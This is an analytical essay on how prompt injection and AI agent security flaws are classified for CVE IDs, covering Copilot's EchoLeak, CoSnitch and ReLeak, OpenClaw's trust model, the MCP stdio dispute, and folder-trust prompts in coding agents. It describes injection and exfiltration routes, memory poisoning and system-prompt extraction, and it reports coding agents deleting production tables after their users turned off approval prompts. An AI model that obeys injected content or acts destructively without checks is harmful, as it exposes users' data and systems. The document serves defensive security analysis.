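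The CVE Program's thinking is close to NVIDIA's. Its AI Working Group, formed in August 2024, has drafted a playbook for organizations that release products containing AI. The draft, which the CVE Board (2025) discussed on October 1, 2025, covers prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files, and is meant to clarify when such flaws should receive CVE IDs. The group emphasized that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Board members wanted precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and were still discussing whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

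According to Zafran, a security company, one of the group's early conclusions is that an injection should generally not receive an ID if it only gets past a detector, but can receive one if it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data. This agrees with the CVE rule on detection techniques that are inherently imperfect. The playbook may still be unfinished. The CVE Program's long notes on its July 2026 forum do not mention it, although the forum was mainly about AI tools that find flaws (CVE Program, 2026). Some participants complained of receiving more findings that ignore a product's trust or threat model.

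An engineer can treat an injection as the first flaw in a chain and assume the attacker starts with every action the harness permits the model to take. OpenClaw's maintainers assessed the gateway tool in essentially this way.

This method fails when there is no further flaw. Suppose a web page contains instructions to email a private file to the page's author, and the agent follows them using a mail tool that the operator had enabled. The harness permitted every call, so no guard failed, but the result is still harmful because no sensible policy would let a stranger have that file. The harm came from a combination of abilities that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* applies the term to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's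 office software. Copilot reads a user's email and shared documents, so it has private data and untrusted content by default. Microsoft can hardly remove either without making Copilot useless, which leaves restricting the ways data can get out.

### Copilot flaws that received CVE IDs

Microsoft classifies injections by their effect on people other than the attacker. An earlier version of its severity table for AI systems rated an injection critical if it let an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user had to click something, the rating dropped to important. Microsoft treated an injection that only influenced the model's output as a content issue.

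Microsoft applies a similar rule to rewards. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* offers researchers up to $30,000, but an injection typically earns nothing if it has no security impact on "users other than the attacker". Older wording excluded injections that led to decisions affecting only the attacker, or to content that only the attacker saw. The current rule is stricter because an injection can change what another person reads without affecting that person's security. For a Microsoft 365 Copilot program in early 2026, Microsoft also excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely.

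The rule resembles Chen's questions about attacker and victim, since people who type a malicious prompt into their own session are usually both.

Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data that the recipient was entitled to see. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the vulnerability, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), before it affected any customers and was adding "defense-in-depth measures." The researchers considered EchoLeak a symptom of a fundamental design flaw in agents built on language models. The two accounts are compatible, since Microsoft could close the leak but could not remove its cause, and the additional measures were hardening against that cause.

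CVE-2026-24301 depended less on the model. The security company Varonis reported it in December 2025 and named it CoSnitch. If someone clicked an attacker's link while logged in to the personal version of Copilot, it would carry out the attacker's request with access to connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Copilot's design relied on users themselves starting any request to those services, which the flaw made untrue.

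Copilot's web page presented the attacker's words as the user's own request, so even a model that perfectly ignored instructions in retrieved text would have followed them. Web developers have long dealt with a similar flaw, cross-site request forgery, in which a page makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. The Copilot flaw is a traditional confused deputy problem, and developers can fix it in ordinary code, as one would expect from NVIDIA's argument.

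Microsoft published its advisory on August 18, 2026, and classified the flaw as command injection (CWE-77) rather than under the newer CWE-1427. It had already fixed the service, so customers had nothing to install, and it said it was issuing the ID for transparency. An ID can evidently be worth having even when it does not help users fix anything, so NVIDIA's second question seems too narrow.

Varonis also found that a web page could leave lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. Here the model did confuse content with instructions, and the attacker was in the same position as the web author in the earlier memory file example. Microsoft's advisory describes information disclosure and does not mention memory, so it is unclear whether the company would consider changing the memory a vulnerability by itself.

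The most recent case gives some support to both sides. On December 3, 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato AI Labs, published ReLeak, a set of three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a malicious email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the underlying problem was again that Copilot did not reliably separate untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and Microsoft's protections against such injections failed to stop the attacks. Yet there are three CVE IDs, one for each route by which the data left: images, generated documents and the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. The sandbox flaw also contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, had stated that the sandbox blocks outgoing network traffic.

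A single ID for "Copilot follows injected instructions" would probably have achieved little, because it would have stayed open from EchoLeak to ReLeak and beyond, with no fixed version to name in an advisory. The three narrower IDs describe flaws that Microsoft could repair, and it did so between September and November. ReLeak is still good evidence for the view that injection itself is the vulnerability. Microsoft closed one route for leaking data in 2025, and the same researchers found three more the following year. They concluded that there had been too little progress.

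### The reports that Microsoft declined

Microsoft judged four reports about Copilot from John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, to be out of scope under its published criteria, according to Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), a Japanese summary of reporting by the news site BleepingComputer. TecnetOne, an IT company, says the reports described direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed Copilot's system prompt, a way around its limits on the types of file a user may upload, and running commands in its isolated Linux environment. Microsoft may rule a report out of scope because, for example, nobody crossed a security boundary, the effect stayed within the reporter's own environment, or the exposed information was of low privilege.

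The command report is the easiest to assess. The environment is built to run code, so running commands there gains the user something only if they reach beyond it. Microsoft took a similar view in 2025, when the Dutch company Eye Security found a way to run commands at system level inside a Copilot sandbox. According to Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025), Microsoft rated that flaw medium severity and paid no bounty. By contrast, the ReLeak sandbox flaw, which let an outsider take another person's data, was rated high severity, at 8.6 out of 10.

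Microsoft's position on system prompts has some outside support. TecnetOne reports that OWASP does not consider exposure of a system prompt to be a vulnerability by itself. The risk comes from putting sensitive data, such as a password, in the prompt or relying on the prompt to enforce security.

Not every CVE Numbering Authority agrees. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-126767 to REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, because a logged-in user could make its assistant reveal the system prompt. The record rates the flaw as medium severity and describes the harm as helping attackers write further injections. Microsoft would probably have declined the same report about Copilot. An attacker would gain about the same from either product, so the difference comes from what each authority assumes the policy forbids.

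The upload report is the most debatable. Russell got around a limit on file types, which is a policy of some kind, but it is harder to say who the victim was. A user who examines a forbidden file in their own session does not obviously harm anyone, especially if they could have given Copilot the contents in another form. But the limit might exist to protect Microsoft's servers from dangerous files, in which case the victim could be Microsoft. A rule that covered only harm to other users would miss this. Microsoft's criteria are somewhat broader because they also cover security boundaries, but a researcher can't tell from outside whether the limit is a boundary, a hardening measure or just a product decision.

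Some experts defended Microsoft by arguing that Copilot's behavior was a known limitation, since language models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. If he is right, the limitation is at least partly due to how Microsoft built and checked Copilot. EchoLeak is another reason to doubt the defense, because it arose from the same limitation and still received a CVE ID.

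Russell's comparison, however, doesn't address Microsoft's argument about boundaries and victims. Claude's refusals suggest that Copilot's checks could be stricter, and Microsoft may have good reason to tighten them, but the refusals aren't evidence that Russell obtained anyone's data or access.

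## Trust models, default settings and unsafe designs

Microsoft and John Russell disagreed about Copilot's boundaries only after he had found ways past some of its limits. A project can settle part of such a disagreement in advance by publishing a trust model, a written statement of which principals it trusts and which boundaries it defends. Researchers can then use the trust model to fill in much of S, the attacker's starting access, and P, the actions the policy forbids, in the earlier test.

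OpenClaw's maintainers describe their trust model in SECURITY.md, a file in the project's public repository. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on users' own devices and takes requests through messaging apps they already have. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the repository had about 388,000 stars, which are public bookmarks, by August 26, 2026. The maintainers are therefore setting the trust model for a very large number of people, many of whom have probably never opened the file.

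### Whom OpenClaw trusts

Work in OpenClaw passes through a gateway, a program that receives messages, applies the permission rules and directs the agents. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* treats anyone who has authenticated to a gateway as a trusted operator of it. The maintainers consider it expected behavior that one operator may be able to see another's data on the same gateway. They recommend one user per machine. People who don't trust each other should run separate gateways under separate user accounts, so that the operating system keeps them apart.

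OpenClaw also trusts plugins, which run inside the gateway's process with the same privileges. A report that an installed plugin reads files or runs commands therefore describes normal behavior. A way to load a plugin without authentication, or to bypass the operator's list of permitted plugins, would be a vulnerability. This policy seems reasonable because code can generally interfere with other code in the same process, so OpenClaw could hardly guarantee containment of a malicious plugin.

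OpenClaw treats memory files as trusted local state because anyone who can edit them has "already crossed the trusted operator boundary". That reasoning doesn't cover the web author in the earlier memory file example, whose text the agent saves. Since the maintainers don't trust the model, an untrusted principal can write to files that the project trusts. The policy partly answers this by counting prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it crosses another boundary, but an operator who relies on the agent's notes might want more protection.

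The model's status has practical consequences, as it did when the maintainers rated the incomplete list of protected settings as a high-severity flaw. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (July 2026) describes another case, in which OpenClaw could send the gateway's credentials to an address the model had chosen on the same machine. Although the operator is allowed to use those credentials, the model is not allowed to decide who receives them. The maintainers added to the advisory that the flaw did not change their trust in authenticated operators and installed plugins.

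A guard can also be a security boundary against one party but not another. OpenClaw can ask the operator to approve a command before it runs. The policy lists these approvals among its security boundaries, but elsewhere describes them as guardrails against accidental commands, not as a way to separate users. These descriptions are compatible because the approvals are meant to stop the model, not other authenticated operators. A researcher can therefore report a way for the model to get a command past the approval step, but the design allows a second authenticated operator to approve a command that the first would have refused.

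### What a report has to prove

The maintainers ask for eight things in a report, including steps to reproduce the flaw, a demonstration of its impact and advice on fixing it. To get the fastest review, a researcher also has to identify the exact file, function and lines, test the latest code or release, and connect the impact to a documented boundary. The researcher must also explain why none of the policy's exclusions applies. The maintainers may close an incomplete report without action.

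OpenClaw's maintainers say they ask for a demonstrated boundary crossing and advice on a fix because AI-driven scanners produce so many findings. The project also pays no bounties and has no budget for them. Asking for a demonstrated boundary crossing is fair in those circumstances, because it separates a vulnerability from odd behavior. Asking for advice on a fix is less fair, because someone can find a serious hole without knowing the code well enough to fix it, and the maintainers give reports without that advice a lower priority.

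OpenClaw's maintainers classify some findings only as hardening. If an operator configures a text filter so badly that certain messages make the gateway hang, the maintainers may repair the filter "as defense-in-depth hardening", but they don't consider the problem a boundary bypass because the trusted operator supplied the setting. They treat gaps in their warnings about risky commands similarly. OpenClaw checks for disguised commands, and these checks can differ depending on where the command will run. A report showing only that one route has weaker checks is a hardening finding, which the maintainers may close or track at low priority. If the same gap let a command bypass an approval or escape the sandbox, it would be a vulnerability.

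### How the exclusions grew

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* was much shorter in February 2026. It listed three exclusions for release 2026.2.12 and five by release 2026.2.22. OpenClaw later expanded the list to 11 and then to 18.

| Version of the policy | Exclusions | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Release 2026.2.12 | 3 | Exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and all prompt injection |
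| Release 2026.2.22 | 5 | Added hostile operators who share a gateway, and attacks that need write access to memory or configuration files |
| Later revision | 11 | Added the behavior of installed plugins, options labeled "dangerous", and commands that run on the host while the sandbox is off; narrowed the exclusion for prompt injection |
| Longest revision | 18 | Added several cases involving altered files in trusted folders, gaps in command warnings, and the limits of approvals |

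The scope changed less than the number of exclusions suggests. The early exclusion for uses that the documentation advises against was extremely broad, and some later exclusions only spell out cases it could already have covered. Ten of the 18 exclusions also have an exception that brings a report back into scope, usually if the researcher shows a bypass of another boundary.

The entry on prompt injection became less restrictive. In February the policy ruled out all "prompt injection attacks". An intermediate version from OpenClaw still did so, although it had already gained the clause about hardening. The version with 11 exclusions ruled out only injections that did not bypass a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary. Under that wording, a researcher who used injected text to escape the sandbox would have had a good case, which the February policy would have excluded.

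### Can a supplier define its flaws away?

A project can respond to repeated reports of the same behavior by changing its policy so that the behavior no longer counts as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's policy lists common types of reports that the maintainers usually close without changing the code, and several of these also appear among the policy's exclusions. An unsympathetic reader could conclude that the maintainers kept reclassifying problems that researchers had found.

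The best argument for a written trust model is that researchers can't test a security boundary until the maintainers have declared it. Suppose a researcher spends a week proving that one operator can read another's conversations. Without a trust model, the maintainers could call this a serious flaw or a feature, depending on how embarrassing the finding was. If a trust model says that operators aren't isolated from each other, the researcher knows beforehand that this finding wouldn't count and can attack the sandbox instead, where a success would. A company that wants to share one gateway among rival customers can also read the policy and choose different software.

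This justifies documenting security boundaries but doesn't show that they are in sensible places. A supplier could declare no boundaries and, by its own account, never have a vulnerability. The CVE Program limits this in two ways. Its definition of a vulnerability includes implicit policies, so the supplier's document isn't the only standard. Also, under rule 4.1.1, CNAs should agree with a supplier that finds a vulnerability in its own product, but there is no corresponding rule for when the supplier finds none.

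OpenClaw expects researchers who report a flaw in a released version to provide evidence from that exact release. It would be fair to judge the report by the trust model published with that release, too. Otherwise, the project could add an exclusion later and reclassify a vulnerability as intended behavior, even though users' computers would be just as exposed as before.

### When a default setting is a vulnerability

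A trust model describes how the maintainers expect people to run the software. Default settings have more influence on how people actually run it, because many users never change them. OpenClaw's sandbox, which can confine the commands an agent runs, is off by default. Under rule 4.1.3 of the CVE Program, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, although the program warns that these decisions can be complicated and may provoke more disputes than others. Six sub-rules give more detail:

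| Rule | What CNAs are to do | OpenClaw's sandbox default |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3.1 | Must make reasonable efforts to understand the defaults; should consider documentation, general knowledge and common uses | The documentation assumes people who trust each other, but some users may share an agent more widely |
| 4.1.3.2 | Should count defaults with poorly documented, surprising or unexpected security behavior | The default is documented, but a related setting could mislead people |
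| 4.1.3.3 | Should count defaults that enable direct exploitation | Depends on whether steering the model is a separate step |
| 4.1.3.4 | May decline to count defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known | It is well documented, but may not be widely known |
| 4.1.3.5 | Should not count well-documented or commonly understood changes that an authorized user makes to the defaults | Does not cover the default itself |
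| 4.1.3.6 | Should agree if the supplier calls a default a vulnerability, or changes it to fix one | The maintainers describe the default as expected behavior |

Whether a default surprises users depends partly on what the product is for. People install OpenClaw so that an agent can do things on their computers, and most of them would expect commands to run there. But OpenClaw's setting for where commands run defaults to "sandbox", which the maintainers explain is only a preference. If no sandbox is active, the command runs on the gateway's own machine. A careful operator who checked only that setting could believe that the agent was confined when it wasn't. That seems a better argument under rule 4.1.3.2 than the mere absence of a sandbox.

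The meaning of "direct exploitation" is less clear. Turning off the sandbox does not by itself give an outsider access, because OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the same machine by default. To run commands on a normal installation, an outsider first has to get text into the model's input that causes it to run them. A default that opened the gateway to the whole internet without a password would be a much clearer case.

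One can reasonably call this indirect, but the newer OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that, by default, commands on the host also run without an approval prompt, which the maintainers call "intentional UX". With both the sandbox and the approval prompt off, a stranger who steers the model may not need to exploit another flaw. The maintainers tell people to assume that the model can be manipulated, so it would be strange for a CNA to treat manipulation as unlikely. The missing sandbox matters less if an operator has limited the agent's tools.

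Rule 4.1.3.4 is the maintainers' best defense. They describe the default in the security policy, explain why they chose it and tell users how to turn the sandbox on. But the rule requires a default to be widely known as well as documented, and a document in a repository is weak evidence that hundreds of thousands of people know about the default. The rule also allows, but does not require, a CNA to decide that a well-known default is not a vulnerability.

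A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) could defend either assigning a CVE ID or declining to. The argument for declining is a little stronger when a person knowingly gives a personal assistant control of their own computer than when an employee adds an agent to a company's chat system, where everyone who can message the agent can use its tools. OpenClaw's documentation once described only a single-user assistant but now also covers teams whose members trust each other, so shared use is no longer rare enough to ignore.

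Another default matters more when people share a gateway. According to the newer documentation, an agent with tools that runs outside the sandbox can by default list, read and search every agent's sessions on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. Sandboxing a session restricts what it can read, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcript. OpenClaw documents this default and does not count it as a vulnerability, because it treats each gateway as a single trust boundary. Still, teammates who trust each other with a shared calendar may not expect to share their transcripts, and under rule 4.1.3.1, CNAs are to consider common uses along with the documentation.

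*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) cites a default in Claude Code that did receive a CVE ID, CVE-2025-55284. A permissive default list of allowed commands let the agent read files and send data over the network without asking the user for confirmation. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4. OpenClaw could cause similar harm with its prompts off, but Claude Code was supposed to ask for confirmation and OpenClaw, by default, is not. A supplier can therefore end up with more CVE IDs because it promised more protection, so counting IDs is a poor way to compare the safety of two agents.

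Rule 4.1.3.5 is easier to apply. OpenClaw marks some options "dangerous" or "dangerously", including one that disables a check on which devices may connect to its web interface. Operators have to turn these options on themselves, and the documentation explains that they weaken the defaults. If an attacker takes advantage of one, the operator had enabled it knowingly, so the CVE rules and OpenClaw's exclusion lead to the same answer.

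The last sub-rule may discourage suppliers from saying that a change to a default setting fixes a vulnerability. If OpenClaw turned the sandbox on by default and said this fixed a vulnerability, CNAs should agree that the old setting was one. The rule would not decide whether it was one if OpenClaw called the same change hardening.

### The dispute over MCP's stdio transport

Separate products built on the same design can share its security problems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and a client in the agent's software uses them. With MCP's stdio transport, the client starts the server on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. The client normally gets the command that launches the server from a configuration.

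Whoever controls the configuration chooses a program for the machine to run. This is harmless when programmers are setting up their own laptops. But some developers built web applications that let other people fill in the configuration, and those people could then run programs on the application's server.

OX Security blames the protocol for this in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, which describes "a critical, systemic vulnerability" in Anthropic's official development kits for Python, TypeScript, Java, Rust and other languages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* dates the claim to April 15, 2026, and repeats OX's estimate that more than 200 open-source projects could be affected.

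OX's figure of 150 million counts downloads, and one developer or automated build can download a package many times. Only applications that let untrusted input reach the launch command are exposed in the way OX describes, so the download count is probably a poor measure of risk. OX also counted more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated that there were up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Its strongest evidence is that its researchers ran commands on six live production platforms. They also submitted a harmless test version of a malicious server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. That is worrying, but it is a failure to vet software and would remain a problem even if MCP launched servers differently.

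According to OX, Anthropic called the behavior "expected" and declined to change the architecture. Anthropic said that the way stdio launches programs is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking the input they pass to it. OX told Anthropic it intended to publish, and Anthropic did not object.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position. The maintainers don't defend the client and server against each other over stdio, because a malicious server can already run code once somebody has started it, and a malicious client controls the server it started. This airtight hatchway argument is sound for what happens after a server has started, but most of OX's findings concern how an outsider came to choose the command that starts it. A visitor to a website does not start with control of the client, so the argument doesn't apply to those reports.

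Another security vendor, ARMO, answers OX by pointing to older software with the same pattern. Since about 2015, the data analysis tool Jupyter has used configuration files that name a program to launch, and ARMO says nobody has called that a critical systemic vulnerability. It also argues that the Dev Containers feature in some code editors is worse, because a project's configuration can run a command on the host machine when someone opens the project. The Jupyter comparison supports Anthropic's case for software on a programmer's own computer more than for a web application that takes the configuration from its visitors. The Dev Containers comparison could equally show that both Dev Containers and the design OX criticized need repair.

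### One ID or many

The CVE rules have a more precise way to approach the dispute. Rule 4.2.14 applies when a product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another product:

- If a secure way to use the functionality exists, the CNA must assign a separate ID to each known vulnerable implementation.
- If no secure way exists, the CNA must assign one ID for all of them.
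- If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign separate IDs.

OX's advice suggests that developers can launch servers securely. It tells them to keep user input out of the launch configuration or to let that input start only trusted commands that the developer configured beforehand. OX also found that Windsurf was the only AI code editor it tested in which an attack needed no interaction from the user. The design therefore seems to allow safeguards such as asking the user before launching a server, which Windsurf could add, though users may still be tricked into approving the launch.

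The affected products received separate IDs. OX lists ten products but only nine distinct IDs, because it gives the same one for Bisheng and Jaaz. That may be a mistake, since two products would normally get different IDs unless they share the vulnerable code.

The boundaries differ between products. In LiteLLM, a logged-in user could run commands on the host (CVE-2026-30623). In Agent Zero, an attacker did not need to log in (CVE-2026-30624). The flaw in DocsGPT let someone who could interfere with network traffic switch a connection to stdio (CVE-2026-26015). In Windsurf, text that the agent read could cause commands to run on the user's machine (CVE-2026-30615). When OX published its list, only LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had patches. A single ID for MCP would have hidden this difference from people deciding whether a particular product was safe to keep using.

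So the rule supports Anthropic's position on where the IDs belong. But a design can be used securely and still lead many developers into the same mistake, and OX's more than 30 disclosures suggest that this one does. With separate IDs, each project has to find and fix its own version of the problem, and new projects can repeat it.

OX proposes that Anthropic change the official development kits so that they launch only commands declared in a manifest or found on an allowlist. This is a good argument for hardening, but the change might protect less than OX implies. OX itself found a way around an allowlist in a product called Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625) by using the arguments of permitted programs. An allowlist meant for every MCP user would also have to permit a huge variety of servers, or developers would turn it off. Even so, a stricter default would probably stop some careless cases, and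 developers with unusual needs could change it deliberately. Anthropic could adopt one without conceding that the protocol had a vulnerability.

### Risky deployments with no broken component

Some incidents involve no faulty product. Salomon and his coauthors describe three developers on one team who had turned off the approval prompts in their coding agents because the interruptions slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials for the company's production databases containing live data. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables.

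The deletions did no harm because the developers had recently created both tables as temporary scratch space and intended to rebuild them. The company reviewed the deletions, found them authorized and did not treat them as security incidents. But nothing in the setup could have distinguished a scratch table from a table of customer records. The agents had the necessary access, and nothing independently checked their commands before they reached the database.

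Salomon and colleagues call this kind of arrangement an "agentic posture vulnerability". The posture is the whole combination of model, tools, credentials, settings and network access. It qualifies if it meets four conditions:

1. The combination persists beyond a single event.
2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the organization has approved or routinely expects.
3. The agent can reach a consequential effect.
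4. That effect exceeds the agent's mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence to attribute and reconstruct it well enough to govern the agent's authority.

The mandate is what the agent was supposed to do, based on the available evidence, including the user's instructions, work tickets and company policy. If that evidence is incomplete, the paper recommends reviewing the case rather than assuming a violation.

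The idea is to record the arrangement separately from the alerts it causes. A security team that investigates a deleted table may find the deletion harmless and close the alert, even though the agent could still do something worse the next day. A record of the arrangement would stay open until somebody changed the access, added a check or formally accepted the risk. For the database case, the paper suggests read-only production access by default, with temporary extra rights when a task needs them and a further authorization step before an agent changes the database structure. The team would then test every affected agent to confirm that the change worked.

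The earlier test of an attacker's gain is of little use here because there was no attacker. The developers had disabled the prompts themselves, and under CVE rule 4.1.3.5, CNAs should not count well-documented changes of that kind as vulnerabilities. Salomon and colleagues accept this exclusion. They want ordinary product defects to keep receiving CVE IDs and intend their term for an organization's own records. They also acknowledge that excessive permissions and poor configuration are old problems.

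Calling such an arrangement a vulnerability could still confuse people, since there is no supplier to notify and no patched version to install. "Dangerous configuration" would describe the database case nearly as well. The proposal adds a comparison between what an agent can do and what its task requires, which a check of individual settings would miss. Giving an agent production access may be appropriate for a database administrator but reckless for someone fixing a web page.

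The fourth condition also depends on someone having written a policy. In the database case, the agents did what their users wanted and the company could reconstruct the events, so the posture qualifies only because it lacked a *required* check. If the company had never required a check before an agent changed a production database, it is hard to say which requirement the developers broke. A company would have to decide where its agents need permission before it could find its posture vulnerabilities, much as OpenClaw had to declare its boundaries before researchers could test them.

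All three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for AI coding agents and could benefit if customers began to track a new category of vulnerability. They disclose this, and the paper does not evaluate any commercial product. The records behind the database case are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them, and the authors do not claim to know how common such cases are. They propose tests of the idea, including one that would compare teams that keep these records with teams that only handle alerts, to see whether the record-keepers close more problems and close them faster.

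## Consent prompts and settings inside a project folder

The developers in the database case had loosened their agents' settings themselves, but an agent also takes settings from the project folder, and a stranger may have written those. Claude Code looks there for a settings file and for a file that lists the MCP servers it should start. Anthropic suggests that teams keep the settings file in the repository so that everyone who downloads the project gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. One programmer can then connect the agent to the team's test database, and colleagues get the connection without setting it up themselves.

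But anyone who can change the repository can also change those settings, as Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of Check Point Research point out in *Caught in the Hook*. They add that developers tend to regard such files as metadata and review them less carefully than code.

### What a folder trust prompt decides

A coding agent normally asks whether the user trusts a project folder before acting on its settings. If the user accepts, the harness will do much of what the settings in a stranger's repository specify, so those actions become part of R(S), the set of things the stranger can reach by permitted means. Starting a program named in the repository is a vulnerability if it happens just before the user answers, but the supplier can call it intended behavior if it happens just after the user accepts.

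A consent prompt works only if the repository cannot supply the answer. Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI both record trust decisions in the user's home folder, outside the project. Claude Code also has a settings file for one user's personal preferences in a project. Permission rules in that file take effect immediately if the user created it, but if the file came with the repository, they take effect only after the user trusts the folder.

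The agent should also remain useful when a user declines to trust a folder. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a "safe mode" in which Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings, connects to no MCP servers and asks before running any tool. A programmer can therefore use the agent to examine an unfamiliar repository before deciding whether to trust it.

### Flaws that acted before the user answered

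Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the trust dialog. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-59536, rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. The victim only had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, attributes the flaw to a bug in the dialog.

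Donenfeld and Vanunu found the flaw while examining how Claude Code starts MCP servers. The harness normally asked the user before starting a server, but a repository's own settings could approve its servers in advance, and the harness then started them immediately. In their test, a harmless calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it. The flaw was a real example of the repository flaw in the imaginary agent.

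CVE-2026-21852 could expose a user's API key, which identifies the account that pays for the model, without running any of the project's code. A repository's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests to the model, and those requests could include the key. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the US government's record, versions before 2.0.65 sent such requests before showing the trust prompt.

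Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key also gave read and write access to files that colleagues had stored in the same online workspace. They report that Anthropic fixed the flaw by delaying all network requests until the user consents. In *TrustFall*, a study by the security company Adversa AI, Utevsky instead describes the fix as blocking project files from changing the address. Of the two fixes, only a block would still protect the key after the user accepts the prompt.

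Other software that the harness starts can cause the same problem. Versions of Claude Code earlier than 1.0.39 could run a project's code through plugins for Yarn, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, before the user accepted the dialog. MITRE (2025) lists this as CVE-2025-65099. Until the user answers, a harness therefore has to ignore the agent's own settings and avoid starting other programs that load settings or code from the folder.

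### When the user accepts without knowing what will happen

Donenfeld and Vanunu's first report to Anthropic, in July 2025, described how a repository could include a hook that ran a command when Claude Code started. The hook ran as soon as the researchers accepted the trust dialog, with no further prompt. They had expected one because the dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission" and Claude Code required separate approval for ordinary shell commands.

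Anthropic treated this as a flaw, and so accepted that a user can press "Yes" without having agreed to what follows. In its advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces, Anthropic acknowledges that the warning "did not properly document" that accepting it would let Claude Code execute files without further confirmation. Anthropic fixed this by making the warning clearer. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2025) lists the severity as 8.7, the same as the later flaw that ran code before the dialog.

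In May 2026, Utevsky at Adversa tested that idea more widely, on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. A repository could define an MCP server that each tool would start once the user accepted the folder prompt. The server started before the model had done anything and ran outside any sandbox with the user's full privileges. All four tools preselected the accepting answer, so the user only had to press Enter.

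| Tool | Did the prompt mention MCP servers? | Did it list them individually? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Gemini CLI's prompt was the most informative. According to Google's documentation, it also lists hooks, custom commands and settings that override the user's own, and it flags dangerous requests such as disabling the sandbox. But according to the same documentation, the whole feature is off by default, which would mean many users never see the prompt.

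Claude Code's prompt became less informative. Before version 2.1, it warned that the project's MCP file could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP disabled. The replacement asked whether the user had created the project or trusted it, and said that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Utevsky objects to the word "here" because an MCP server can read files anywhere in the user's account, including saved keys and other projects.

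Anthropic declined the report, saying that the trust dialog is the security boundary for everything a project configures and that accepting it is consent to the full project configuration. In its view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the dialog, whereas the boundary is working as designed when code runs afterwards. Adversa did not dispute that boundary but questioned whether users knew what they were agreeing to. Utevsky considered the behavior a convention shared by all four tools and thought separate reports to the other vendors were no longer the right response, so the study includes only Anthropic's verdict.

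If a repository's settings try to turn off permission prompts for Claude's built-in tools, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. It had no comparable warning for MCP servers, even though these can run without the model choosing to use a tool. Anthropic explained this apparent inconsistency by saying that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that adding a warning to one as defense in depth did not imply that the other was missing a boundary.

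This use of the distinction is fair, because a supplier that hardens one feature hasn't promised to harden all the others. But users don't see the supplier's classification, and someone who has seen the red warning could reasonably expect another before something at least as dangerous.

There is a good case for Anthropic's broader position. A programmer who trusts a repository will usually build it and run its tests, and either step can execute any code the author has written. For that programmer, an MCP server that starts a few minutes earlier gives the author little or no new ability. No prompt can list every consequence of trusting a project, and people who see too many prompts learn to press Enter without reading them.

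The argument is weaker for people who open a repository to find out whether it is safe. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, the usual convention among developers is to look at what is inside before running it. Someone who asks an agent to explain unfamiliar code may not intend to build it, and could easily take "trust this folder" to mean "let the agent read it".

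### Tenable's report about file names

Microsoft had already relied on folder trust when it responded to a 2025 report about Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* found that version 0.28.0 added the names of files in the open folder to the user's prompt. The model could treat a file name as an instruction and run a program from the folder, sending data to an outsider. The attack did not always work, and some of its actions needed the user's approval.

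In October 2025 Microsoft told Tenable that this was not a security vulnerability because it matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, the editor's version of the folder prompt. Microsoft did not plan to fix it. Tenable rated the flaw medium and argued that users may approve an agent's actions quickly without fully understanding them, especially since many projects ask people to run a setup program.

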